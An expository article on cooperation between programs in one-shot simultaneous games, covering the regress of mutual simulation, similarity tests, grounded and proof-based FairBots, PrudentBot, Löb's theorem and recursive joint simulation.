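# Testing for similarity instead of simulating the other player in one-shot simultaneous games

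## One-shot games and the regress of mutual simulation

In a one-shot simultaneous game, each player chooses an action once, without seeing what the others choose. In some of these games, each player would cooperate if, and only if, the other did the same. Since neither can see the other's choice first, each has to predict it. When the players are computer programs, or decide by procedures exact enough to write as programs, the most direct way to predict the other player's action is to simulate them by running their program. But if both players do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and they nest without end. A player can avoid this regress by using a similarity test, which checks whether the other's decision procedure is like their own without first working out the other's action.

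### The standard game

Most work on the problem uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version of it to Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview. Two strangers each choose between raising the other's payoff by 3 and raising their own by 1, and each cares only about their own payoff. Game theorists call giving the 3 "cooperating" and taking the 1 "defecting". That makes four possible outcomes, with Row's payoff first:

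| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

We call this the standard game. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) use the same numbers. More generally, the gift can be worth any amount G above 1. If both players cooperate, each gets G. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets G + 1. If both defect, each still gets 1.

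The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in 2025, gives an example with this structure. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. If each values the cap they have at 1 and the other cap at 3, the payoffs match those in the table. A swap leaves both with 3, and someone who keeps one cap and receives the other has 4.

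If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating, which means that it does better whatever the other player does. The same is true for Column. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion.

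A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the standard game. A player who switches from it to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to defecting rises from 3 to 4. The only equilibrium therefore gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

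Game theorists usually explain cooperation in such games by repetition. Under a rule called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Suppose a payoff next round is worth a fraction γ of the same payoff today. Endless cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting today brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation therefore holds whenever γ is at least 1/3, an undemanding condition, provided the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Reputation allows third parties to punish defection too. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear of defections from their neighbours, so a player who cheats one partner can lose the cooperation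 of another.

Players in a one-shot game can't punish a defection in a later round or copy an earlier move, and the standard game also leaves out anyone else who might hear of a defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as one example. In another, two charitable funds each allocate their final $10,000. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. In the only equilibrium, both funds spend everything on cleaning streets and get 30,000 units each. If both had spent everything on fighting global warming, each would have got 40,000.

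The difference between one round and many came up as early as 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. The colleagues did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once.

### Letting programs choose

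A player in the standard game would like to say "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", but with simultaneous moves it is unclear what that sentence could commit anyone to. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave it a definite meaning by having the players choose programs instead of actions. In this *program game*, each player submits a computer program. A computer runs both programs, each of which can read the other's text and outputs an action. The players then receive the standard game's payoffs for those two actions. They still move simultaneously, because neither player sees the other's program before submitting their own.

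If Row submits program p and Column submits program q, Row's action is p(q), the output of p when it receives the text of q, and Column's action is q(p). A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. For Row, with u standing for Row's payoff, that means

u(p(q), q(p)) ≥ u(p′(q), q(p′)) for every alternative program p′,

and Column must satisfy the matching condition. In other words, a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

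The alternative p′ appears twice on the right-hand side, which creates new possibilities. In the ordinary game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting doesn't change the other's action, and so always gains 1. In the program game, the switch changes the text that the other program reads, and the other program may respond to the change. Defecting therefore no longer dominates, though mutual defection is still a stable outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium in plain actions survives as an equilibrium between programs that ignore their input, so if both players submit "always defect", neither can gain by switching to another program.

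Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this set-up is convenient because the players are the people who submit the programs, so ordinary game theory applies to them unchanged. The drawback they note is that the program game leaves open how a program should itself reason about a program like it.

Many programs in this setting have to refer to their own text. For instance, a program that simulates its opponent must pass its own text to the opponent's code. A program cannot simply quote its whole text inside itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. In Fortnow's model, each program instead receives both programs' texts as input. Tennenholtz added a keyword to the programming language, MYPROGRAM, which stands for the text of the program that contains it.

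Neither device is strictly necessary. Oesterheld (2022) observes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that programmers can write programs that reproduce their own source code, known as quines. A quine stores a template with a gap in it and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. This produces the program's full text, because the same string serves once as instructions and once as data. Tennenholtz traces this double role of programs, as instructions and as files to read and compare, to John von Neumann's early work on computers. By 1988, J. V. Howard had used the idea in a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when its input was a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) describe in *Program equilibrium*.

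Self-reference of this sort causes no regress. The text of a program is finite, and it is complete before anything runs.

### Two programs that run each other

For a player willing to cooperate only with cooperators, the obvious program is one that runs the other program against itself and makes the same move as that program. This program, the copier, cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects.

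The copier also works when one player commits first and the other replies, as Oesterheld explained to Filan. Suppose Row submits the copier and Column chooses a program only after seeing it. Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the copier will make the same choice. Column therefore cooperates, and both get 3.

The order of moves would not be enough without the commitment. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a Prisoner's Dilemma with one player moving after the other. Each farmer would gain from the other's help, but the one who receives help on the first day has no selfish reason to return it on the second. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvest. With the standard payoffs, a second mover whose partner has already cooperated gets 3 by imitating and 4 by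 defecting. Imitation helps only if the second mover is committed to it before the first mover acts, and submitting a program that can no longer be changed commits its owner in this way.

Now let both players submit the copier at the same moment. The computer starts with Row's action.

1. Row's copier starts. Its first instruction is to run Column's program with Row's program as the opponent.
2. Inside that run, Column's copier starts. Its first instruction is to run Row's program with Column's program as the opponent.
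3. Inside that run, a second run of Row's copier starts, with exactly the inputs it had in step 1.

Step 3 repeats step 1 two levels further down. After any number n of steps, n runs are open, and none can return an answer until the run inside it does. Computing Column's action produces the same nested runs. Fortnow calls this "infinite regression". A faster computer does not help, because it only opens new runs sooner.

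Two programs can simulate each other forever without being exact copies. A program might compare its text with the other player's, cooperate if they are identical, and otherwise run the other program and copy its action. This program halts at once against itself, and so does a version with one comment changed. When the two versions meet, their texts differ, so each simulates the other and neither produces an action. Checking that a program halts against itself therefore does not show that it will halt against a nearly identical program.

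Theorists differ in how they handle payoffs when a program never produces an action. Tennenholtz restricts the players to a simple language without loops, in which every program halts, which excludes the copier. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that are "mutually halting", meaning that every program in the set outputs an action against every program in the set. Fortnow allows any program, reduces payoffs a little for each step of running time, and gives zero to a player whose program never halts. Under that rule, two copiers earn less than two defectors. Oesterheld mentions the option of treating a non-halting program as if it had chosen a default action, such as defecting.

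With defection as the default, three simple programs produce these payoffs:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copier** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Column has already committed to the copier, Row does best by always cooperating, as in the sequential case. With simultaneous submission that pair is unstable, because if Row always cooperates, Column can switch from the copier to "always defect" and get 4. A pair of copiers is also unstable, because either player could switch to "always cooperate" and raise both payoffs from 1 to 3. Among these nine pairs, only mutual defection is an equilibrium. So even when a default rule supplies the missing answer, naive copying does not lead two players to cooperate when they move simultaneously.

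### Incoherent pairings

The philosopher Peter Danielson looked for programs that would do well against a variety of likely opponents, including themselves, and he allowed programs to read and execute one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which summarises his work, calls a pair of programs "incoherent" if they enter endless loops and so make no move. Its example is two programs that each try to find out whether the other cooperates or defects and then do the opposite. It suggests that pairing one of these programs with a program that copies the other's move may be even worse.

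The two examples fail in different ways, and Van der Hoek and colleagues offer a useful notion for telling them apart. They treat each program as a condition that its player's action must meet, and call an outcome *coherent* if every action in it meets its condition. Coherence depends only on whether the two sets of instructions are compatible, not on payoffs or rationality.

| Pairing | Coherent outcomes | If each program runs the other |
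|---|---|---|
| Copier and "always cooperate" | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Copier and copier | Both cooperate, or both defect | Endless loop |
| Opposer and opposer | One cooperates and the other defects, either way round | Endless loop |
| Copier and opposer | None | Endless loop |

When two copiers play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their programs, and the programs don't determine which one occurs. A copier and an opposer have no consistent outcome. If the copier cooperates, the opposer must have cooperated, but an opposer facing a cooperator defects. The same contradiction arises if the copier defects. Two opposers with identical text have two consistent outcomes, in each of which one player cooperates and the other defects. They can't produce either outcome, because two copies of a program without randomness must act alike when given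 the same inputs.

Repairing the copier means choosing between the outcomes when two are coherent, and the choice should be cooperation. When no outcome is coherent, the only repair is to make at least one program stop doing what it was designed to do.

Danielson required a successful program to be able to move against many others and to score well when it did. "Always defect" moves against everything but earns only 1 against its own copies. "Always cooperate" earns 0 against any program that recognises and exploits it. Straightforward copiers and opposers fail because they cannot move when they meet. Danielson constructed programs that cooperate with themselves. His designs lead to a second regress, which is about reasons and would remain even if every computation finished.

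### The regress of conditions

A correct prediction that the other player will cooperate does not by itself give a self-interested player a reason to cooperate, because if the other will cooperate regardless, the best reply is to defect and get 4. A link between the two actions would give a reason: the other cooperates if I do and defects if I don't. Danielson's rule of "reciprocal cooperation" is to cooperate when this link holds and defect otherwise. A related rule, which the philosopher David Gauthier advocated under the name "constrained maximization", requires only that the other would cooperate if one cooperated oneself. The two rules differ against an unconditional cooperator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player following Danielson's version of constrained maximization cooperates there and gets the payoff for mutual cooperation, 3 in the standard game, while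 a player following his version of reciprocal cooperation defects and gets 4.

Suppose I will cooperate only if you will cooperate if and only if I do, and you apply the same standard to me. Each player's condition is then about the other's condition, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a 2009 post on questions he had not been able to answer. Your cooperation depends on my action and on whether my action depends in the right way on yours, which in turn depends on whether yours depends in the right way on mine. Each attempt to state the condition in full adds another clause.

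This regress differs from that of the two copiers. A copier's condition is simple, one level deep, and causes a loop only when the computer tries to evaluate it against another copier. The regress of conditions arises earlier, when a player is still trying to state the condition. A time limit with a default action would end any loop, but it would not help the player decide which condition to adopt.

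Nigel Howard, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as probably the first to study such strategies systematically, arranged them in levels. At the lowest level, the players choose actions. At the next level, Column can choose a rule for responding to Row's action: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. At the level above that, Row can choose a rule for responding to Column's *rule*. Each rule refers only to the level below it, so the rules can't form a loop.

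At this third level cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Let Row cooperate if Column's rule is "imitate" and defect against the other three. If Column imitates, both cooperate and Column gets 3. "Always defect" would give Column 1, and the other two rules would give 0, because Column would end up cooperating with a defector. Row cannot improve either, since defecting against an imitator would give Row only 1. The calculation is correct, but the players need to have agreed beforehand who imitates and who chooses at the level above, and the encyclopedia's entry raises the question of how they would decide that. The hierarchy removes the circularity by giving the players unequal roles, much as letting one of them commit first does.

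Yudkowsky reported that his theory worked only where the other party's decision depended solely on the choice of the agent using the theory. Some problems are defined that way. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is very good at reading faces will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller really will pay $100 on reaching town. The driver's decision depends on the traveller's, with no further chain of dependence. The Prisoner's Dilemma can take the same form through symmetry. If I can expect the other player to reason about a mirror image of my problem and reach the mirror image of my conclusion, the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and neither of us has to work out how each decision depends on the other. For choices that are not symmetrical, or for many agents whose decisions each depend on how the others' decisions depend on theirs, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no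 general solution "except in the special case of predictable symmetry".

Readers of the post questioned that exception. One commenter thought the step from "this player is like me" to "this player will decide as I do" was too weak without a proof of similarity, which no human could supply. Another pointed out, correctly, that identical strategies need not yield identical actions if the strategies are random. If two copies each toss their own fair coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, each of the four outcomes will occur a quarter of the time, so the copies will act differently half the time and receive an average payoff of 2. Symmetry guarantees matching actions only for procedures that don't use independent randomness. There is also a dispute about whether even a perfect match gives a player any reason to cooperate. The answer depends on whether players should weigh what their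 choice indicates about the other player (evidential decision theory) or only what it causes (causal decision theory).

### Making prediction stop, or doing without it

One of the two ways theorists have answered the computational regress is to keep prediction but ensure that it ends. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) has the program cooperate unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise do as its opponent does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that when two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without simulating any further. Critch (2016) has programs with limited resources search for proofs about each other instead of running each other. Duclaux and colleagues regard simulation and proof as two forms of the same thing, because a simulation that finishes is a proof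 of what the program does. With either method, the program determines what its opponent will do and then acts on the result.

The alternative is to test whether the players are similar, without predicting the opponent's action. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses the strictest possible test: it cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. It never calls the other program, so simulations can't nest. Comparing two finite texts takes a finite number of steps, and the result depends only on the texts, which both players fixed before either program ran. The program also avoids the regress of conditions by checking directly for the kind of symmetry that Yudkowsky singled out.

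The two approaches are not completely distinct. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) counts the identical-text program as similarity-based and groups it with a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if its own cooperation implies its opponent's. That program searches for a proof, as a predictor might, but it tries to prove a connection between the two actions, and it can succeed without first establishing what either action will be.

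## Ways to predict the other player without looping

Oesterheld stops two copiers from running each other forever by adding one line at the start of the program. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program, and otherwise it behaves like the copier. This program is called the *grounded FairBot*. A FairBot is any program that cooperates if it finds that the other program cooperates with it, and the random first line allows this one's simulations to end.

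### A copier that sometimes doesn't look

When two grounded FairBots meet, each run of a program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its move. Row's program will probably run Column's, which will probably run Row's, and so on, until one run cooperates outright. Each earlier run then copies that move, back to Row's original program. A chain can end only in cooperation, so both players cooperate with certainty, however small ε is.

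Let N be the expected number of runs in a chain, counting the original one. The original run always takes place, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another run in the same position. Therefore N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, a chain has 100 runs on average, of which 99 are simulations. The chance of more than 500 runs is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Computing Column's action takes a separate chain, so the whole game takes 200 runs on average.

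Cooperation must also be a best reply. Suppose Column submits the grounded FairBot and Row submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. A simulated run of Row's program receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. Column's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Row receives G whenever Column cooperates and 1 whenever Row defects, so Row's expected payoff is

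G[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + Gε + p[G(1 − ε) − 1].

Raising p helps Row, or at least does no harm, as long as G(1 − ε) is at least 1. Cooperation is therefore a best reply if ε is at most 1 − 1/G, which is 2/3 in the standard game. Oesterheld gives this limit in his 2022 note.

With ε at 2/3, a chain would average only 1.5 runs. But raising ε also increases the grounded FairBot's losses to a program that always defects. Because the grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates blindly, the defector gets 1 + 3ε and the grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε. Those payoffs are 1.03 and 0.99 at ε = 0.01, but 3 and 1/3 at ε = 2/3. Smaller gifts require longer chains. If G were 1.1, ε could be at most 1/11, so a chain would average at least 11 runs.

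The grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The run that cooperates outright corresponds to the first round, and each run that encloses it corresponds to a later one. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor γ, and it must be at least 1/3, the same minimum that γ had for grim trigger in the repeated standard game. Oesterheld's construction can turn any strategy that responds only to the other player's last move into a program for the one-shot game, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy. The construction doesn't work for grim trigger, which depends on every earlier round.

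Filan objected that the repeated calls looked wasteful, since a smaller ε means more runs that change nothing. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a compiler could avoid most of them. It could detect that the chain must end in cooperation and that every later step copies that result, and so return "cooperate" without making the calls. It would only need to recognise a few common patterns, rather than search for proofs in general.

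### More than two players

The repair fails when each program has several others to simulate. Suppose a program faces n opponents and simulates all of them unless it cooperates outright, which it does with probability ε. Each run then starts n(1 − ε) more on average, so the expected total is infinite whenever n(1 − ε) is at least 1. With two opponents and ε = 0.01, the average is 1.98, and the tenth level of simulation alone has an expected total of about 926 runs.

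The program may also never stop. Let h be the probability that a run with two opponents finishes. A run finishes if it cooperates outright or if both of the runs it starts finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and for ε below 1/2, h is the smaller one. At ε = 0.01, h is 1/99, so the program runs forever about 99 times out of 100. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves more generally that the chance of halting is below 1 whenever each run directly starts more than one other on average.

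One remedy is to simulate a single opponent chosen at random. Take a three-player dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, themselves included, or keeps 2. If one player starts defecting with probability q, each of the others will defect with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because they may detect the defection directly or through each other. On average, the deviator gains q from defecting and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from the others' defections, so there is no net gain if ε is at most 1/3.

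This works because the others can punish a defector without knowing who it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give a game in which punishment requires knowing who defected. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Player 1 simulates Player 2 and sees it defect, Player 2 may have defected first, or may have been punishing Player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. If Player 1 punishes the wrong player, the 3 goes to the one who defected first.

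A program can simulate every player without looping if all the simulations stop together. Before the game, every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below a threshold ε, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the list with the first number removed. It can also remove two or three numbers to see what the programs would have done at earlier steps. All runs at a given step use the same shortened list, so they reach the stopping number together. A shortened list looks like any other random list, so a program can't behave differently because it is being simulated.

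The number of runs still multiplies at each level, and for small ε the expected running time is still infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. However, most of these runs are duplicates. Storing and reusing each result (memoization) leaves one run per player at each step. With three players and ε = 0.01, there are on average 99 earlier steps, so 297 distinct simulations.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

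A *folk theorem* describes which outcomes can be equilibria. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if they all set out to punish, which is 1 in the standard game. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with a shared random list, their programs can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs in which every player gets more than their minimax payoff. A program can use the history of simulated moves to punish any player who departs from the plan.

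Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own, and its simulations of the others may not match what they do. Some outcomes then become unattainable. In the paper's example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this if both hire lawyers, who enforce a split of 9 each, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

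Suppose Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout a chain of simulations. Any one prediction by Pirate 2 or Pirate 3 will show Pirate 1 defecting either at every step or at no step, so each of them detects the plan with probability at most 3/4. They detect it independently, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. In those cases Pirate 1 gets 9. In the other 7/16, Pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when not, an average of 13. The overall average is 10.75, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, Pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

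Even with more elaborate simulations, the pirates provably can't sustain full cooperation if their programs use each other only by running each other, have no shared randomness, and don't refuse to halt as a punishment. Under these conditions, simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem guarantees for programs that compare texts.

The standard game avoids this problem. Row gets 3 if Column cooperates, plus 1 if Row defects, so each part of the payoff depends on only one player's action. Economists call this property additive separability, and the folk theorem holds for games that have it, even with private random numbers. The pirates' game is not additively separable because a lawyer's effect depends on whether someone else hires one too.

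In some other games, a program can do better by simulating the same opponent more than once. In one example, Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to Player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose Player 2's program keeps everything with probability q. If Player 1 simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4, Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This exceeds 2 for small q, so Player 2 gains by occasionally keeping everything. If Player 1 simulates it twice and requires both simulations to return the $4, Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2. Always returning the $4 is then a best reply. Running two simulations doesn't set off a growing number of further simulations here, because Player 2's program can return the money without simulating anyone.

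### Watching a simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) moves the simulation out of the programs and into a device that both players watch. Its players also decide what to do when it is time to act, instead of committing to programs in advance.

A single simulation would not lead the agents to cooperate. The agents who watch it know that they are real, so each gains 1 by defecting, whatever they saw. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either. This is like a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

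The simulated agents therefore get the same device, and so do the agents in their simulation. At each level the device has some chance, say 1%, of not simulating further. The innermost pair then acts without seeing a simulation. The pair one level up sees what they did and acts, and so on out to the real pair, whose actions alone determine the payoffs. By assumption, simulated agents care only about what happens in the real world.

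This game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, with the innermost simulation as its first round. If the device simulates with probability p, the chance that round t is the real one is pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p). A repeated game with discount factor p gives the payoffs of round t the same weight, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Every strategy therefore earns the same expected payoff in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games also applies to this one, for any number of players.

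After watching some simulations, an agent must act without knowing whether another pair is watching in turn. With a 1% chance of refusal, the probability that the agent is real is 1%. Suppose everyone follows grim trigger. If the agent defects and is real, it gets 4. If it is simulated, everyone further out sees the defection and defects, so the real payoff is 1. Defecting therefore yields an average of 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. A program that always defects gets the same 1.03 against a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01.

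The equivalence applies to the bad equilibria of repeated games as well as the good ones. Mutual defection remains stable. One agent can also use grim trigger to extort the other, for example by demanding that the other cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the harm to be limited in practice, because players would have to agree to use the device and wouldn't if they expected to end up worse off.

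The method depends heavily on agents being unable to distinguish a simulation from reality. The paper discusses two objections to this. One is that simulation might be unable to reproduce consciousness, so a conscious agent would know it was real. The other is that a capable agent could expose the simulation by running some randomly chosen experiment. If simulation depth had a fixed limit, an agent that saw the maximum number of simulations would also know it was real and defect. Cooperation would then unravel, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

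### Two programs that look for proofs

A program can also predict its opponent without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, this FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so "always defect" scores 1 against it, not 1.03.

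Two such programs cooperate when they meet. This isn't obvious, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to leave both stuck. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. All of them either predicted defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

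The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It states that if a proof system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. So the system can prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. Even a sound system, which proves only true statements, cannot prove the conditional for "0 = 1", because it could then prove that 0 = 1.

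Let A be the statement "Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's", and let B be "Column's FairBot cooperates with Row's".

1. Row's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true. By the same reasoning, if A is provable, B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. Putting these together, if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true. The proof system can establish this much from the texts of the two programs.
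4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
5. Each program's search therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Both players submitting FairBot is an equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so a player who submits another program can get a payoff of at most 3.

Two copiers' instructions allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here, what the programs try to prove determines the outcome. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, the logic doesn't depend on which action is the good one. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, will defect against each other by the same five steps.

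Duclaux and colleagues used a transposition argument to settle the open question of what happens when FairBot meets this reversed program. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so any proof that the reversed program cooperates has an equally long counterpart showing that FairBot defects. Both proofs can't exist within the search limit, because FairBot would find the first and cooperate, contradicting the second. So neither search succeeds, FairBot defects by default, and the reversed program cooperates by default and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their framework in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

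### Searches that end

The original FairBot can't be run, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is provable. Critch replaced the unlimited search with a search through all proofs of at most k characters. The new program always finishes, but the five steps need a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

Critch proved such a version. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. The proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. The bounded theorem then implies that p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. The theorem requires the search limit to grow fast enough to fit the argument itself, because writing down the number k takes about log k characters and proving that another proof exists takes more. For proof systems designed for easy checking, Critch expects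 that extra space to grow only in proportion to the length of the original proof, so a limit of k characters is ample once k is large. Below the threshold, the searches may fail, in which case the programs defect.

Critch showed that two programs with different limits and different texts also cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program searches further when its opponent's text is longer. The programs can be written in different languages, such as C++ and Python. Barasz and colleagues add that even the programs' axioms may differ, provided that their proof systems have enough in common to carry out the argument.

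### Programs that always cooperate

FairBot and the grounded FairBot both cooperate with a program that always cooperates, so they get 3 when they could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against "always defect". An unconditional cooperator doesn't defect against "always defect", so PrudentBot defects and gets 4. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

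The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. To prove that FairBot defects against "always defect", PrudentBot has to show that FairBot won't find a proof that "always defect" cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that falsehood, and FairBot would cooperate. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for the second test.

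Barasz and colleagues proved that this kind of proof-based program needs a third program, or some similar device, to cooperate with FairBot but not with an unconditional cooperator. A program that looks only at how its opponent behaves towards it can't treat the two differently, because if it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as an unconditional cooperator does.

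Whether it is wise to exploit an unconditional cooperator depends on whether a strategic opponent chose it. Barasz and colleagues argue that the world is full of things that "cooperate" regardless of what anyone does. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to spread it in return. Oesterheld told Filan that a strategic opponent might choose at random between "always cooperate" and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with "always cooperate". Anyone who exploits the first program then loses the cooperation of the second. He also noted that PrudentBot's test only approximates checking whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected.

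No design can avoid every trap of this kind. For any two programs in Barasz and colleagues' class that behave differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. One such program cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with "always defect", so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against "always defect".

### Simulators meeting provers

Two players who accept the case for prediction might still choose different methods, but Oesterheld proved in 2022 that this needn't prevent cooperation. Suppose Row submits the proof-based FairBot and Column the grounded one. Row's program cooperates if it is provable that Column's does. If Row's program cooperates, so does Column's, either outright or by copying Row's. So if Column's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem makes it provable. Row's program finds the proof and cooperates, and so does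 Column's. Column's program runs Row's at most once and Row's runs nothing, so the chain of simulations is short.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment because a grounded FairBot, which cooperates with "always defect" with probability ε, would fail a test that required certain defection. In Oesterheld's version, an opponent passes the test if it provably defects against "always defect" with probability at least θ. The two bots cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

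With that change, any pairing of the three programs is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate, as long as ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. In the standard game they earn the following payoffs.

| Program submitted | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against any of these three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.01** | 3 | 0.99 | 3 |
| **Proof-based FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
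| **PrudentBot, θ at most 0.99** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Oesterheld's proofs put no limit on the length of the search. He thinks a limit would make little difference for FairBot, but notes that it matters more for PrudentBot, where some questions about limited searches remain open.

### What prediction costs

Simulation's main drawback is run time. If one run of the opponent takes a minute, a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 takes about 100 minutes on average against another grounded FairBot, and it can't run the simulations in parallel because each one waits for the next. The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the program in a few lines of Python and raises the same concern about run time. Time limits can rule out simulation entirely. Filan took part in a tournament for short JavaScript programs, where any entry that ran too long was disqualified, and he thought simple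 checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing in that setting.

A proof search's running time doesn't depend on ε, but it can be much longer. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, too many for a program to try them all. It would need a way to find the Löb argument directly. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions of their programs might need "intractably long computations", and they present their theorems as showing that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

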